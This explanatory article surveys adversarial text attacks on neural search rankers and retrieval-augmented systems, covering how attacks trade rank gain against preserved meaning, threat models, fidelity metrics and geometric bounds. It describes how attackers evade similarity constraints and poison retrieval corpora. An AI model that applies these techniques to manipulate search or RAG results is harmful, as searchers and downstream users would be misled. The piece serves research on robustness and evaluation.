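# Content fidelity and ranking gain in adversarial text attacks on search systems

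## What does a ranking attack change, and what must it keep?

An adversarial text attack on a search system is a deliberate edit to a page's wording that exploits a weakness in the ranking model so that the page ranks higher for some query. It is a form of search engine optimisation, the practice of making pages rank well, that search companies forbid. Spammers used to do it by stacking keywords. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) observe in their survey, *Robust Neural Information Retrieval*, that keyword stacking still affects neural rankings but is easy to detect, so research has turned to subtler edits. Any such edit may also change what the page says, which the page's owner usually wants to keep the same.

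### From millions of pages to a ranked list

The best ranking models are too slow to run on every page in a large collection, so search systems work in two stages. *Overview of the TREC 2019 deep learning track* (Craswell, Mitra and colleagues, 2020) describes a common arrangement in which a fast method picks the top candidates for a query and a full machine-learning model reorders only those. The fast method is often BM25, a formula that scores a document by the query words it contains and gives rare words more weight. Dense retrieval, the newer option, uses a model to convert every document in advance into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with related meanings close together. The model then converts each incoming query too, and the system fetches the documents with the nearest embeddings.

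A neural ranking model, or ranker, does the reordering. It is trained to score how well a document answers a query. Many attack studies target cross-encoders, which take the query and the document as one input and so can relate each word of the query to each word of the document. *The Evolution of Reranking Models in Information Retrieval* (Pandit, Mahendru and colleagues, 2025) describes other designs. A ranker based on the language model T5 generates "true" or "false" for a query and a document, and the probability of "true" is the score. Rankers built on large language models often take a batch of documents and output an order without scoring individual documents.

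Commercial engines are more complicated than this. According to a trial exhibit on the US Department of Justice website, Google's traditional ranking was in the style of BM25, and learned signals came later. Google's *How AI powers great search results* describes BERT, a language model added to Search in 2019, as helping to both retrieve and rank pages, always as part of an ensemble. A laboratory attack on a single ranker therefore tests one component of such an engine.

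An attack can fail at either of the two stages. The ranker only reorders the pages that the retriever passes on, so a page the retriever misses never reaches the ranker. *SentAttack* (Wei, Hu and colleagues, 2026) attacks the retriever for this reason. Most studies in this field avoid the problem by choosing a target document (the page whose rank the attacker wants to raise) that is already among the candidates.

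### What the attacker can edit and observe

Studies of ranking attacks usually assume that the attacker has limited control. In *Led to Mislead*, Bigdeli, Khosrojerdi and colleagues (2026) let the attacker change only the target document's text, before the search engine indexes it. The attacker cannot influence the ranker, other people's pages or users' queries. Attacks differ in how much of the text they change. *RobustMask* (2025) lists edits to characters, words and phrases, and other attacks insert or rewrite whole sentences. Bigdeli and colleagues only insert text, leaving every original word in place.

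What the attacker can see of the ranker varies more, and it changes how hard the task is. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *PRADA*, distinguish these levels of access:

- With white-box access, the attacker has the ranker's internal parameters and can compute its gradients, which show how the score would respond to a small change in each word.
- With score-based access, the attacker can submit queries and read the relevance score of each result, but has no view of the internals.
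- With rank-only access, which Wu and colleagues call "decision-based", the attacker sees the order of the results and no scores.

Rank-only access is closest to what a user of a public search engine has, but it is awkward to work with because an edit that raises a page's score without moving it past the next page up appears to do nothing. Attackers often get round this by training a surrogate model to imitate the ranker, using ranked lists collected from it, and then using the surrogate's gradients to guide their edits. Liu and colleagues think this approach is effective because ranked lists supply plenty of training data. However, the amount of data depends on the length of the lists. Wei and colleagues object that earlier studies assumed access to as many as 1,000 results per query, while a retrieval-augmented system (one in which a language model writes an answer from retrieved documents)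 typically returns five to ten.

### One page, two edits

Take an invented query, *how often should I water a cactus*, and an invented shop page:

> Finwell pots keep soil moist for weeks. Order before Friday for free delivery.

Suppose the page sits at position 60. The shop could change one word and add another:

> Finwell pots keep cactus soil watered for weeks. Order before Friday for free delivery.

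Or it could start again:

> Water a cactus every two weeks in summer and once a month in winter. Choose a pot with drainage holes.

Suppose either version would reach position 15. The rank gain, the number of positions a document rises after the edit, is 45 in both cases. But the light edit still advertises the pots and the delivery offer, while the rewrite no longer mentions the product, so visitors who come to the page won't find it there. The two versions differ in content fidelity, the degree to which the edited document keeps the original's meaning. A change of meaning between the original and the edited document is called semantic drift.

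### The problem as researchers state it

Wu and colleagues turned this into a constrained problem, which has become the standard way to pose it. The attacker looks for an edited document d′ such that

Rank_L(q, d′) < Rank_L(q, d), subject to Sim(d, d′) ≥ ε.

Here q is the query and d is the target document before the attack. The edited document d′ is d plus a perturbation p, the attacker's changes to the text. The ranker scores every candidate against q and sorts them into a list L, and Rank_L is a document's position in that list. Position 1 is the top, so a smaller number is better, which explains the direction of the inequality. The function Sim scores how similar two texts are in meaning, and Wu and colleagues compute it with the Universal Sentence Encoder. The threshold ε is the lowest similarity to the original at which an edited document is accepted.

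Both cactus edits satisfy the inequality on ranks, since 15 is less than 60, so whether they qualify depends on Sim and ε. If Sim returned 0.9 for the light edit and 0.4 for the rewrite (again invented figures), a threshold of 0.8 would admit only the light edit and a threshold of 0.3 would admit both. Because q does not appear inside Sim, the constraint compares the page only with its own earlier version and does not measure whether the page answers the query.

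PRADA, the attack that Wu and colleagues built on this definition, has further limits, including a cap on how many tokens (words or pieces of words) can be altered. The cap was 50 tokens for documents averaging 1,129 words and 20 for passages averaging 58. Twenty words is about a third of an average passage, so on short texts the cap alone would protect little of the meaning.

Other authors pose the problem a little differently, and the differences matter for the trade-off. Bigdeli and colleagues require the edited page to reach the top k positions, for a chosen k, where Wu and colleagues accept any rise. Liu and colleagues replace the constraint with a sum. Their attacker maximises

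K − Rank(q, d′) + λ · Sim(d, d′),

where K is the length of the list that counts and λ sets how much similarity is worth in positions. A threshold rules out a low-fidelity edit however high it climbs. A sum only charges for it. With the figures above, the cactus rewrite gains 45 positions and gives up 0.6 of similarity, so unless λ is above 75 the sum prefers the rewrite to leaving the page alone.

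### Why the meaning has to stay

The simplest reason to preserve a document's message is that the attacker wants users to see it. Bigdeli and colleagues call the target document the payload, which may be an advertisement, a political claim or misinformation. They call the text injected to raise its ranking the attack vector. If the vector dilutes or contradicts the payload, the attack fails even if the page reaches the top of the ranking. For this purpose, only the message has to survive, so the cactus shop could lose a sentence about its opening hours.

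Concealment is a separate motive for preserving content, because a page that suddenly departs from its subject may draw the attention of readers or spam filters, and its promotion may then be short-lived. How much this matters depends on the setting. Wei and colleagues explicitly do not require their edits to be imperceptible, arguing that in advertising or in poisoning a document collection, the page only has to be retrieved and serve its purpose. Their attack makes a conspicuous change by attaching an entire relevant document to the target.

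The last reason to preserve a page's content is that a researcher who claims to have exposed a flaw in a ranker has to show that the ranker was wrong to promote the page. The cactus rewrite does not show this, because it answers the query and the original did not, so a good ranker should move it up. The light edit is better evidence, because the page still does not say how often to water a cactus. High similarity to the original serves as a proxy for the ranker being wrong, on the reasoning that a page whose meaning has hardly changed cannot have become much more useful. The proxy is imperfect because one added sentence can give a faithful page a true answer, and whether such an edit is an attack at all is disputed.

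So a single number, Sim, has to serve purposes that do not ask for quite the same thing.

### Fidelity, fluency and stealth

Papers on these attacks often praise their edited pages as "natural" or "imperceptible", but these words cover several properties that don't always occur together. Content fidelity is how closely the edited page's content matches the original's. Fluency is whether the edited page, considered alone, reads as well-formed language. Stealth is whether the manipulation escapes the notice of a human or automatic observer.

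The cactus rewrite is fluent but has almost no fidelity. If the shop had kept its text and pasted the query three times at the end, it would have preserved the message but made the text less fluent. If it had instead added a grammatical sentence about cactus diseases in the middle of the delivery terms, the offer would be intact and the sentence would read well enough by itself, but a customer might wonder why it was there.

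Wu and colleagues asked three annotators to judge the properties separately in 1,080 texts, a shuffled mix of originals and attacked versions. The annotators graded the language from 1 to 5, marked each text as attacked or not, and graded each attacked version from 0 to 2 for consistency with its original. Bigdeli and colleagues list fidelity, fluency and stealth as separate objectives, but they define fluency to include being hard for filters to detect, which overlaps with stealth. In the survey by Liu and colleagues, the automatic measures of "naturalness" are spam detection, grammar checking and perplexity (how surprising a language model finds the wording). None of these compares the edited page with the original, so a page could do well on all of them even if it had lost its message entirely.

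### Counting the gain

Papers often report three measures of success. The success rate is the share of attacked documents that rise in rank, by any amount unless the paper states a target rank. Wu and colleagues compute this share for each query and then average over queries. With 200 queries and nine target documents per query, the average covers 1,800 attacks. The top-10 rate is the share of target documents that reach the first ten results, where Liu and colleagues note that users focus most of their attention. The average rank gain, which several papers call "boost", is the mean number of positions gained.

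Success rate and average rank gain can favor different attacks, because the success rate counts a climb from position 60 to 59 the same as a climb to position 1. In *One Word is Enough*, Karmakar, Saha and colleagues (2026) compared a one-word edit with PRADA, giving both white-box access to the same T5-based ranker. On one set of queries, PRADA raised more of the targets, 69.8% against 65.2%, but the one-word edit had a slightly larger average gain, 11.8 positions against 11.6.

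Starting position distorts the comparison much more, so an average rank gain means little without the range of starting positions. A page at position 60 can gain at most 59 places, while one at position 1,000 can gain 999. Bigdeli and colleagues generated sentences to promote pages from positions 51 to 100 and from the very bottom of a list of 1,000. With the best sentence for each page, the mid-ranked pages gained an average of 59.2 positions and the bottom-ranked pages 781.1. Yet 62.2% of the mid-ranked pages reached the top ten, compared with 29.1% of the bottom-ranked pages.

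### The test collections

Nearly all of these experiments use data from the collection introduced in *MS MARCO* (2016), which contains about a million anonymised questions from Bing's search logs and 8.8 million passages from 3.6 million web documents. A companion collection holds 3.2 million full documents. The Deep Learning Track of TREC, an evaluation series in which the US standards institute NIST supplies the relevance judgements, uses the same passages with new queries, 200 released in 2019 and another 200 in 2020. NIST judged passages for 43 of the 2019 queries. *Overview of the TREC 2020 Deep Learning Track* (Craswell, Mitra and colleagues, 2021) reports that it did so for 54 of the 2020 queries. Karmakar and colleagues attack only the judged queries, while Bigdeli and colleagues use all 200 from each year.

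Rank gain can be computed without relevance labels, but showing that the ranker erred requires them. MS MARCO often marks only one passage per query as relevant, and *Shallow pooling for sparse labels* (2021) stresses that these labels are incomplete. An unlabelled target may therefore be a good answer that the ranker had placed too low. This weakens the argument of Wu and colleagues, who saw the single label as an advantage because a target picked at random is then unlikely to be the relevant passage. The TREC judgements are much fuller and use a four-point scale, on which a passage that "seems related to the query but does not answer it" counts as not relevant. The lightly edited cactus page would probably receive that grade.

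## Why does a higher rank tend to cost original content?

A page usually ranks low for a query because it lacks the information the searcher wants. The cactus shop's page, for example, has nothing on how often to water. To raise the page's rank, an attacker has to insert text that the ranker associates with a good answer, such as the words of the query or sentences like those in higher-ranked pages. The page loses some of its original content if this text replaces it, and even if nothing is removed, the original content makes up a smaller share of the page.

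Raising a page's rank tends to remove some of its original content, but not always. A page that already answers the query, but in words the ranker handles badly, may rise after a few word changes without losing any content. How much content a page loses depends on how far the original page is from the query and on what the attacker's method rewards.

### When only rank counts

In PRADA, Wu and colleagues look for the perturbation p that minimises Rank_L(q, d + p), an objective with no fidelity term. Ranks move in whole positions and provide no gradient, so they substitute a loss that shrinks as the page's score overtakes its competitors' scores. Minimising this loss alone would mean changing words for as long as the score improved, whatever happened to the meaning. Only separate limits protect the meaning: the cap on altered tokens, a shortlist of synonyms for each word, and the similarity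 threshold.

Wu and colleagues also removed a limit from their optimisation method, which normally pulls the altered word embeddings back towards the originals after each step. They found that this restricted the embeddings' movement and gave poor results. The replacement words in the finished page are still all synonyms, which gives the meaning some protection. But the change illustrates the conflict, because a fidelity limit restrains the same movement that raises the rank.

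The attack by Bigdeli and colleagues has a similar gap in its last training stage. A generated sentence earns a reward of 1 if the page reaches the top k and 0 if it does not, regardless of whether the sentence contradicts the page. Fidelity depends on other parts of the design. The attack leaves the original text unchanged, and the researchers excluded sentences from their training data that answered the query outright or fell below a coherence threshold. They are more concerned about attacks that rewrite the page, such as AttChain, in which a language model revises it repeatedly using higher-ranked pages as a guide. They warn that these revisions may change the page's stance.

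In repeated ranking contests, human publishers also gradually made their documents more like the previous winners, according to a 2017 study by Raifer and colleagues cited in *The Search for Stability* (Madmon, Pipano and colleagues, 2023).

### A ceiling on similarity to the query

In one simple kind of search system, geometry determines exactly how much fidelity a page must lose to score higher. Suppose a dense retriever ranks pages by the cosine similarity between the query's embedding and the page's embedding, and Sim, the fidelity measure, is cosine similarity computed with the same encoder (the model that turns text into embeddings). Each text can then be treated as a direction in space, and both the ranking score and Sim depend only on the angles between these directions.

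Let θ be the angle between the query and the original page. A threshold of ε allows the edited page to turn away from the original by at most arccos ε, the angle whose cosine is ε. The attacker does best by spending the whole allowance on a turn straight towards the query, which leaves an angle of θ − arccos ε. A turn in any other direction leaves a larger one. The highest query similarity the edited page can reach is therefore

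S_max = cos(θ − arccos ε) if θ > arccos ε, and 1 otherwise.

In the second case the allowance is large enough for the page to reach the query's own direction.

The step that needs justifying is that no detour does better. Schubert (2021), in *A Triangle Inequality for Cosine Similarity*, supplies it while working on a different problem, how to speed up similarity search. Cosine similarity does not obey the triangle inequality, the rule that a detour is never shorter than the direct path, but the angles themselves do. Schubert's version of the ceiling needs no angles at all. With s = cos θ, it is

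S_max = sε + √((1 − s²)(1 − ε²)).

Take a page whose similarity to the query is 0.30, which puts it about 72.5° away.

| Similarity threshold ε | Largest turn allowed | Highest query similarity |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0° | 0.30 |
| 0.98 | 11.5° | 0.48 |
| 0.95 | 18.2° | 0.58 |
| 0.90 | 25.8° | 0.69 |
| 0.80 | 36.9° | 0.81 |

Giving up the first 0.02 of similarity to the original raises the ceiling on this page's query similarity by 0.18, more than the whole step from 0.90 down to 0.80 does. Cosine hardly changes at small angles, so a turn of 11.5° lowers similarity to the original by only 0.02 but covers a good part of the angle to the query. Even a threshold of 0.95 would let this page nearly double its query similarity.

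The formula also gives the limit for a target score: a page that reaches a query similarity of t can keep a similarity to its original of at most cos(θ − arccos t). For t = 0.70, the page has to turn by about 27°, which limits its similarity to the original to 0.89. If the tenth-ranked page scores 0.70 and the other pages stay as they are, no edit that keeps more than 0.89 can bring this page into the top ten. A page that started at 0.60 could get there and keep 0.99. This is one reason why the starting rank matters so much when studies report their results.

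*Feature-Space Smoothing* (2026), a paper on guaranteeing the robustness of model representations, gives a lower bound that corresponds to the upper bound above. If an attacked input keeps a similarity of γ to its clean version, and the clean version had a similarity of a to the correct target, the attacked input's similarity to that target cannot fall below γa − √((1 − γ²)(1 − a²)). With γ = 0.95 and a = 0.70, the lower bound is 0.44. An attacker trying to lower a page's rank would face that limit under the same threshold.

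### From directions to sentences

The ceiling can be derived without an experiment. It is only an upper bound, because text is discrete. The ideal edited page has a particular direction, and there may be no readable text with that direction. A writer can only replace one wording with another, and most replacements move the page partly in other directions.

Adding text to a page roughly shows how a real edit moves the page's embedding. In a theoretical appendix, Wei and colleagues treat the embedding of two joined texts as a combination of their separate embeddings, with an allowance for error. Suppose the attacker adds a text whose embedding exactly matches the query's. If the added text counts as much as the original, the joined page's embedding lies halfway between the original and the query, with a similarity of 0.81 to each. If the original counts three times as much, the similarity is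 0.96 to the original and 0.55 to the query. Both results lie on the ceiling, the best that any addition could do. A real added sentence would fall short of it because it has its own subject and wording. Every original word remains in these examples, so the lost similarity to the original comes from dilution.

Added passages can also weaken one another. *MIRAGE* (2025), which describes an attack that weaves several likely queries into a document, warns against inserting too many. A page has one embedding, which cannot be close to widely separated queries at once, so extra queries blur its representation of specific facts and can lower retrieval for the queries the attacker wanted.

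### How real attacks get past the ceiling

The derivation assumes that the same encoder ranks the page and measures its fidelity, but most studies use two models. Wu and colleagues, for example, attacked a ranker based on BERT and measured similarity with the Universal Sentence Encoder. With two models, an edit can greatly change the ranker's representation of the page while leaving the similarity score almost unchanged.

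*Generalised Eigenvalue Geometry of Semantic Adversarial Attacks* (Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari, 2026) calculates how much an attacker gains from a mismatch between the attacked model and a "proxy" model that measures meaning. For small changes of wording, it compares the squared distance each change moves the attacked model's embedding with the squared distance it moves the proxy's. The largest ratio of the first to the second is the attackability index. If an attack may move the proxy's embedding by at most η, it can move the attacked model's embedding by up to η times the square root of the index. When the two models are the same, the index is 1 and the attacker gains nothing. The index has no upper limit when some change of wording moves the attacked model's embedding but not the proxy's, because the attacker can make that change without using any of the allowed η.

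A large index does not guarantee a successful attack, because the free movement may not help the attacker. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari tested their theory on FinBERT, which classifies the sentiment of financial sentences, with a Sentence-BERT model as the proxy. They estimated the geometry from real paraphrases and found that the greatest possible squared movement was typically about 30 times the greatest squared movement that counted towards changing the label.

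Their experiment also suggests how much discreteness matters. The continuous theory predicted that up to 97% of 185 sentences were open to attack. Actual paraphrases, with a median of 35 per sentence, could change the label for only 39%, and at the smallest budgets no paraphrase qualified. The researchers attribute the gap partly to how few useful directions the paraphrases covered and partly to the theory's linear approximation, which exaggerates vulnerability. The percentages are for a classifier and don't carry over to search rankers, but an attacker on a search system also has to find real sentences.

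A longer embedding can also raise a passage's rank without lowering its measured fidelity. Some retrievers rank by dot product, which multiplies the cosine by the lengths of the two embeddings, whereas a cosine measure of fidelity ignores length. *Reproducing HotFlip for Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Dense Retrieval* (2025) reports that passages generated to attack one retriever, Contriever, had embeddings of length 8.51, against 1.69 for normal passages. At five times the normal length, a passage with a cosine of only 0.30 to the query would outscore a normal passage with a cosine of 1. But these passages were generated for the attack, and it is unclear whether a faithful edit of an existing page could lengthen its embedding nearly as much. Attacks on another retriever, Dragon+, produced embeddings only slightly longer than normal. *GASLITEing the Retrieval* (2024) also found that dot-product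 retrievers were generally more susceptible to attack, though it presents this as a correlation and does not establish the cause.

Rankers also respond to things that hardly affect a similarity score, such as where in the page a change occurs. Wu and colleagues compared PRADA with cruder methods, one of which replaced 50 words of a web document with random words. With this method, 65.9% of documents rose when the replaced words were at the start and 10.7% when they were at the end, although the USE similarity was almost identical (0.909 and 0.911). This is probably because BERT accepts at most 512 tokens and the average document is more than twice that long, so its end may never reach the ranker. Short passages fit in whole, and for them the pattern reversed, with 9.3% rising after changes at the start and 20.7% after changes at the end.

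On the same short passages, replacing about 20 words with words from the query raised the rank of 99.5% of the targets and left a USE similarity to the original of 0.856. Random words at the start raised fewer targets and left a similarity of only 0.781. The amount of original content lost in gaining a higher rank therefore depends heavily on which words the attacker changes.

Finally, even a single encoder limits only how far embeddings move, which doesn't necessarily limit changes in meaning. *Unsupervised Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Continuous Space for Dense Retrieval* (2025) describes an attack that generates documents whose content is irrelevant but whose embeddings are close to those of existing documents. Such a document could pass a strict similarity threshold while keeping none of the original's content.

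### Threshold or penalty

An attacker who wants to keep some of the content can set a threshold for similarity to the original or penalise drift from it. In the single-encoder system, the two methods are equivalent. If the attacker maximises query similarity plus λ times similarity to the original, the best direction is that of q + λd, the sum of the query's embedding and λ copies of the page's. With λ = 3, this is the earlier case in which the original counts three times as much as the addition, and the attacker stops at a similarity of 0.96 to the original and 0.55 to the query. A threshold of 0.96 would have given the same result. With real pages and whole-number rank positions, the two methods can select different edits. A threshold gives no credit for fidelity beyond ε, so the attacker has every incentive to drift as far as it allows, while a penalty rewards fidelity at every level.

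An early example of this tradeoff comes from image search. Zhou, Niu and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Ranking Attack and Defense*, altered either the images in a ranked list or the query image. For an image in the list, they set a hard limit on the change to each pixel. In their tests on handwritten digits, looser limits let the chosen image rise further. It started on average 50% of the way down the list. With pixel values running from 0 to 1, a limit of 0.01 brought it to 44.6%, a limit of 0.1 to 12.7% and a limit of 0.3 to 2.1%. When the same image had to rise for ten queries at once, the loosest limit brought it only to 17.9%.

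Altering the query image posed an extra problem. A search with a picture of a lamp might start returning shelves and toasters, which would give the attack away. Zhou and colleagues therefore added what they called a semantics-preserving term:

total loss = attack loss + ξ · preservation loss.

The preservation loss, weighted by ξ, grows when the images that best matched the original query fall in the ranking. The method also keeps the pixel limit, so it combines a penalty with a threshold. A text attack can be structured the same way, except that it needs to preserve the meaning of the page instead of the query.

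A fixed ξ proved too weak. In the journal version, *Adversarial Attack and Defense in Deep Ranking*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2021) explain that the preservation loss is negligible at first, but that the optimiser later tends to sacrifice the protected images to improve the attack. They made ξ grow exponentially with the preservation loss, up to a cap of a billion. A penalty that steep behaves much like a threshold, because beyond a certain amount of damage no realistic gain can offset further damage.

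Text attacks also mix the two approaches. *EMPRA* (2024), an earlier attack by Bigdeli's group, sets a minimum similarity for the page's "core content", explicitly to prevent semantic drift. *Multi-granular Adversarial Attacks against Black-box Neural Ranking Models* (2024) combines a budget of changed words with a weighted reward. Each successful edit receives its gain in relevance score divided by the number of words it changes, plus β times a naturalness score. To produce the naturalness score, ChatGPT rates the page's similarity to the original and its fluency, each from 0 to 1, and the method adds the two ratings. Fluency can therefore make up for lost content. A page rated 0.5 for similarity and 1.0 for fluency gets the same naturalness score as one rated 0.8 and 0.7.

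Some penalties do nothing to protect the original content. *SilentRetrieval* (2026), an attack on retrieval-augmented systems, rewards similarity to the query and penalizes awkward language. It sets the limit at a perplexity of 50 because about 95% of ordinary documents in one collection scored below that. The penalty keeps the text readable, but a fluent page on another subject would not be penalized.

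### What drift costs the publisher

The weight λ is easier to interpret in economic models of publishing, where it stands for a loss that the publisher actually bears. Madmon and colleagues give each publisher a payoff of

(probability of ranking first) − λ · (distance from the initial document).

Madmon and colleagues then show how competition can make a publisher give up more of its original content just to keep its rank. Suppose two publishers start with the same document, which is far from what users want, and the search engine always puts the document closest to the query first. Each has an even chance of winning. If one moves very slightly towards the query, its chance rises from a half to 1 and it loses almost none of its original content. The other can reply by moving slightly further. Both documents drift until another step would lose more in content than it gains in rank, and one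 publisher then does better by going back to its original text. The other can then retreat most of the way and still win, and the contest can begin again. They prove that this game has no stable outcome when λ is above ½.

Dekel, Madmon and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Dynamics of Strategic Publishers in Generative AI Ecosystems*, extend the model to search systems that write an answer and cite sources. They describe the penalty for drift as a failure to convey the publisher's original intent, and they let λ differ between publishers. A shop whose page exists to sell one product would have a high λ, and a site that exists only to attract visitors would have a low one. In their model, a page earns citations by being close to the generated answer. That answer is itself partly an average of the retrieved pages, so a publisher's target moves with everyone's edits, including its own. If the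 answer were simply the average of five pages, an edit to one page would move the answer a fifth as far in the same direction.

### The trade-off frontier

With two goals in conflict there is usually no single best attack, but some attacks are clearly worse than others. The trade-off frontier is the set of attacks for which no alternative gives at least as much rank gain and fidelity and more of one. Suppose the cactus shop had two further options besides the light edit and the full rewrite (all figures invented):

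| Edit | Rank gain | Similarity to original |
|---|---|---|
| Light edit | 45 | 0.90 |
| Added watering tip | 48 | 0.75 |
| Half the page rewritten | 57 | 0.60 |
| Full rewrite | 45 | 0.40 |

The full rewrite is not on the frontier, because the light edit gains as many positions and keeps more of the content. The other three are on it, because switching from any one of them to another loses either positions or content. Choosing among them requires deciding how much content to give up for each position gained.

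The example also shows that a threshold and a penalty can select different edits. A threshold of 0.70 selects the watering tip, which has the largest rank gain among the edits that qualify. A weighted sum of rank gain and λ times similarity never selects the tip, for any λ. The half-rewritten page has a higher total when λ is below 40, and the light edit has a higher total when λ is above 40. At exactly 40, those two tie and both beat the tip. The tip loses because it lies in a dip in the frontier, below the straight line joining its neighbours. This problem does not arise in the single-encoder system, where the ceiling is itself the frontier and is a smooth curve with no dips.

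A frontier drawn from experiments includes only the attacks that someone has tried, so a new attack can push it outwards. It also applies only to one set of queries and target documents, one ranker and one measure of similarity. Replacing the Universal Sentence Encoder with a different measure changes every fidelity score, so an attack may drop off the frontier even though its edited pages are the same.

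## How is preserved meaning measured?

The constraint Sim(d, d′) ≥ ε doesn't specify how to compute Sim, and researchers do so in different ways. The simplest measures count the words an attacker changed. Others compare embeddings of the two texts or use a model to check whether the edited page follows from the original. In some studies, people judge the similarity. In the formulas below, |d| and |d′| are the numbers of tokens in the original and edited pages.

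### Counting changed words

The share of words changed, which papers call "perturbation percentage", is

PP = 100 × words changed / words in the original.

The light edit of the cactus page replaces *moist* with *watered* and adds *cactus*, which makes two changes to a 13-word page, or 15%. Every word has the same weight, so replacing *moist* with *damp* counts as much as replacing it with *dry*, even though *dry* reverses the claim.

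Percentages from different papers may also be based on different counts. Karmakar and colleagues count tokens, while Wu and colleagues count words. Wu and colleagues report 13.0% for methods that replaced 50 words in each web document, but 50 words is only 4.4% of their average document. Short documents may have raised the average percentage, or the count may have covered only the part of each document that the ranker reads.

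Token edit distance, or Levenshtein distance, is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into the other. A program finds it by comparing ever longer openings of the two texts:

D(i, j) = min{ D(i − 1, j) + 1, D(i, j − 1) + 1, D(i − 1, j − 1) + c }.

D(i, j) is the distance between the first i tokens of the original and the first j tokens of the edited page, and c is 0 if token i of the original matches token j of the edited page and 1 if they differ. If each word counts as a token, the light cactus edit has a distance of 2 and the full rewrite has a distance of 20. A distance of 20 is large for a 13-word page but very small for a long article, so it helps to divide by |d|.

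Bigdeli and colleagues report edit distance and the number of inserted tokens. They define inserted tokens relative to the original's length, but their figures look like plain counts. For the stronger version of their attack, CRAFT, both measures average 19.9 on mid-ranked MS MARCO passages. The two should be equal when an attack only adds text. PRADA, which swaps words, inserts 0.1 tokens on average but has an edit distance of 13.1, so the number of inserted tokens doesn't show how much a substitution attack changes a text. The entry for PAT, an attack that only adds trigger words at the start of a page, must be a mistake. It lists 11.2 inserted tokens and an edit distance of 6.3, but every added token is at least one edit.

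ROUGE-L recall measures how much of the original wording survives in order:

ROUGE-L recall = LCS(d, d′) / |d|.

LCS is the length of the longest common subsequence, the longest series of words that both texts contain in the same order, with gaps allowed. The light cactus edit keeps 12 of the 13 words and scores 0.92. The full rewrite keeps only *weeks* and scores 0.08. Lin designed the measure in *ROUGE* to compare automatic summaries with human ones. In Lin's example of how word order affects the score, "police kill the gunman" scores 0.75 against the reference "police killed the gunman", while "the gunman kill police" scores 0.5. A change of tense lowers the score as much as any other wrong word, because only exact matches count.

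The formula divides only by the length of the original, so added text does not change the score. "Finwell pots do not keep soil moist for weeks" reverses the meaning of the original sentence but contains all its words in order, so it scores a perfect 1. The 1.0 that Bigdeli and colleagues report for CRAFT therefore follows from leaving the original text in place, and it would have been the same if an inserted sentence had contradicted the page.

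### Comparing embeddings of whole texts

USE similarity allows for synonyms, which word counts cannot do. If u and v are the Universal Sentence Encoder's embeddings of the original and edited texts,

USE similarity = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖),

where u · v is the dot product and ‖u‖ is the length of u. Cer, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *Universal Sentence Encoder*, describe two versions of the encoder, each of which converts an English text into 512 numbers. One uses a transformer, a network that represents each word in the light of all the others. The other averages the embeddings of the text's words and adjacent word pairs, then passes the average through a further network. Wu and colleagues chose the averaging version for their evaluation because it encodes long documents quickly.

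Averaging loses most of the word order. "Police killed the gunman" and "the gunman killed police" describe opposite events but contain the same four words, so the encoder can distinguish them only by their word pairs, and they share one pair of three. Averaging also makes the encoder less sensitive to small edits as the text grows. One word is 1/58 of the word average in a typical MS MARCO passage and 1/1,129 in a typical document. The final embedding doesn't necessarily change in proportion, because a trained network comes after the averaging, but a small edit to a long page changes that network's input very little.

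Cer and colleagues tested both versions on pairs of sentences that people had rated for similarity. The averaging version's scores correlated at 0.72 with the human ratings, and the transformer version's at 0.78. A correlation of 0.72 accounts for only about half of the variation in the ratings, and whole web pages are probably harder to compare than single sentences.

For this test they converted the cosine into an angular similarity,

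1 − arccos(cosine) / π,

which they found worked better on average than the raw cosine. PRADA and the one-word study use the raw cosine, which makes small changes look smaller. A cosine of 0.95 corresponds to an angular similarity of 0.90.

Wu and colleagues compute USE similarity in two ways. At document level, they encode each text whole. At sentence level, they pair the sentences of the two texts and average the scores:

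sentence-level similarity = (1/n) Σ cos(uᵢ, vᵢ),

where uᵢ and vᵢ are the embeddings of the i-th pair and n is the number of pairs. Pairing suits word substitution, which leaves every sentence with an obvious counterpart. An inserted sentence has none, so anyone who applies the measure to insertions has to decide how to count it.

The sentence-level score is an average, so it also hides a single badly altered sentence. If one sentence in 50 scores 0.4 and the rest score 1, the average is 0.99. Reporting the lowest sentence score as well would reveal the damage. Across the 11 attacks that Wu and colleagues compared, scores at the two levels never differed by more than 3 points out of 100.

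### Matching tokens with BERTScore

Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019), in *BERTScore*, introduced a measure that compares texts token by token but accepts near matches. They developed it for grading machine-written text, such as translations, against human references. A language model gives each token an embedding that depends on the surrounding words, so *bank* has different embeddings beside *river* and beside *loan*. The method then pairs each token with the most similar token in the other text. If xᵢ are the embeddings of the original's tokens and yⱼ those of the edited page's tokens,

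recall R = (1/|d|) Σᵢ maxⱼ cos(xᵢ, yⱼ),

precision P = (1/|d′|) Σⱼ maxᵢ cos(xᵢ, yⱼ),

F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

Recall falls when an edit removes original content, and precision falls when it adds unfamiliar content. F1 combines the two, so it is unclear from a low F1 alone which occurred. Several tokens can match the same token in the other text, so an attacker who repeats words already on the page loses little precision.

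Zhang and colleagues offer an optional weighting that gives rare words more influence. Each token's weight is the negative log of the share of reference texts that contain it. With this weighting, changing the name *Finwell* would affect the score more than changing *for*.

Raw BERTScores are hard to read because they occupy a narrow range. To spread them out, Zhang and colleagues estimate a baseline b, the average score of randomly paired sentences, and rescale:

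rescaled score = (raw score − b) / (1 − b).

The software's documentation, as reproduced in CERN's *bert-score 0.3.13*, includes a sample comparison whose F1 is 0.959 before rescaling and 0.759 after. These figures imply that two unrelated English sentences would typically score about 0.83 with that model, so a raw score of 0.9 indicates much less similarity than it seems to. Interpreting a BERTScore therefore requires knowing which model produced it and whether the researchers rescaled it.

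BERTScore is also limited by text length. According to PyPI's *PyTorch implementation of BERT score*, the software cuts off texts after 510 tokens when it uses BERT, RoBERTa or XLM, so edits beyond that point don't affect the score. MS MARCO passages fit easily within this limit, but the average document is longer.

### Checking whether the edited page follows from the original

Embedding measures compare how alike two texts are, which is a different matter from whether one supports the other. A text entails a sentence if a reader who accepts the text should also accept the sentence. Bardas, Mordo and colleagues (2025), in *White Hat Search Engine Optimization using Large Language Models*, use entailment to check pages that a language model has edited to rank higher. They first compute what they call raw faithfulness:

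RF(d′, d) = (1/n) Σ 1[TT(d, d′ᵢ) ≥ 0.5].

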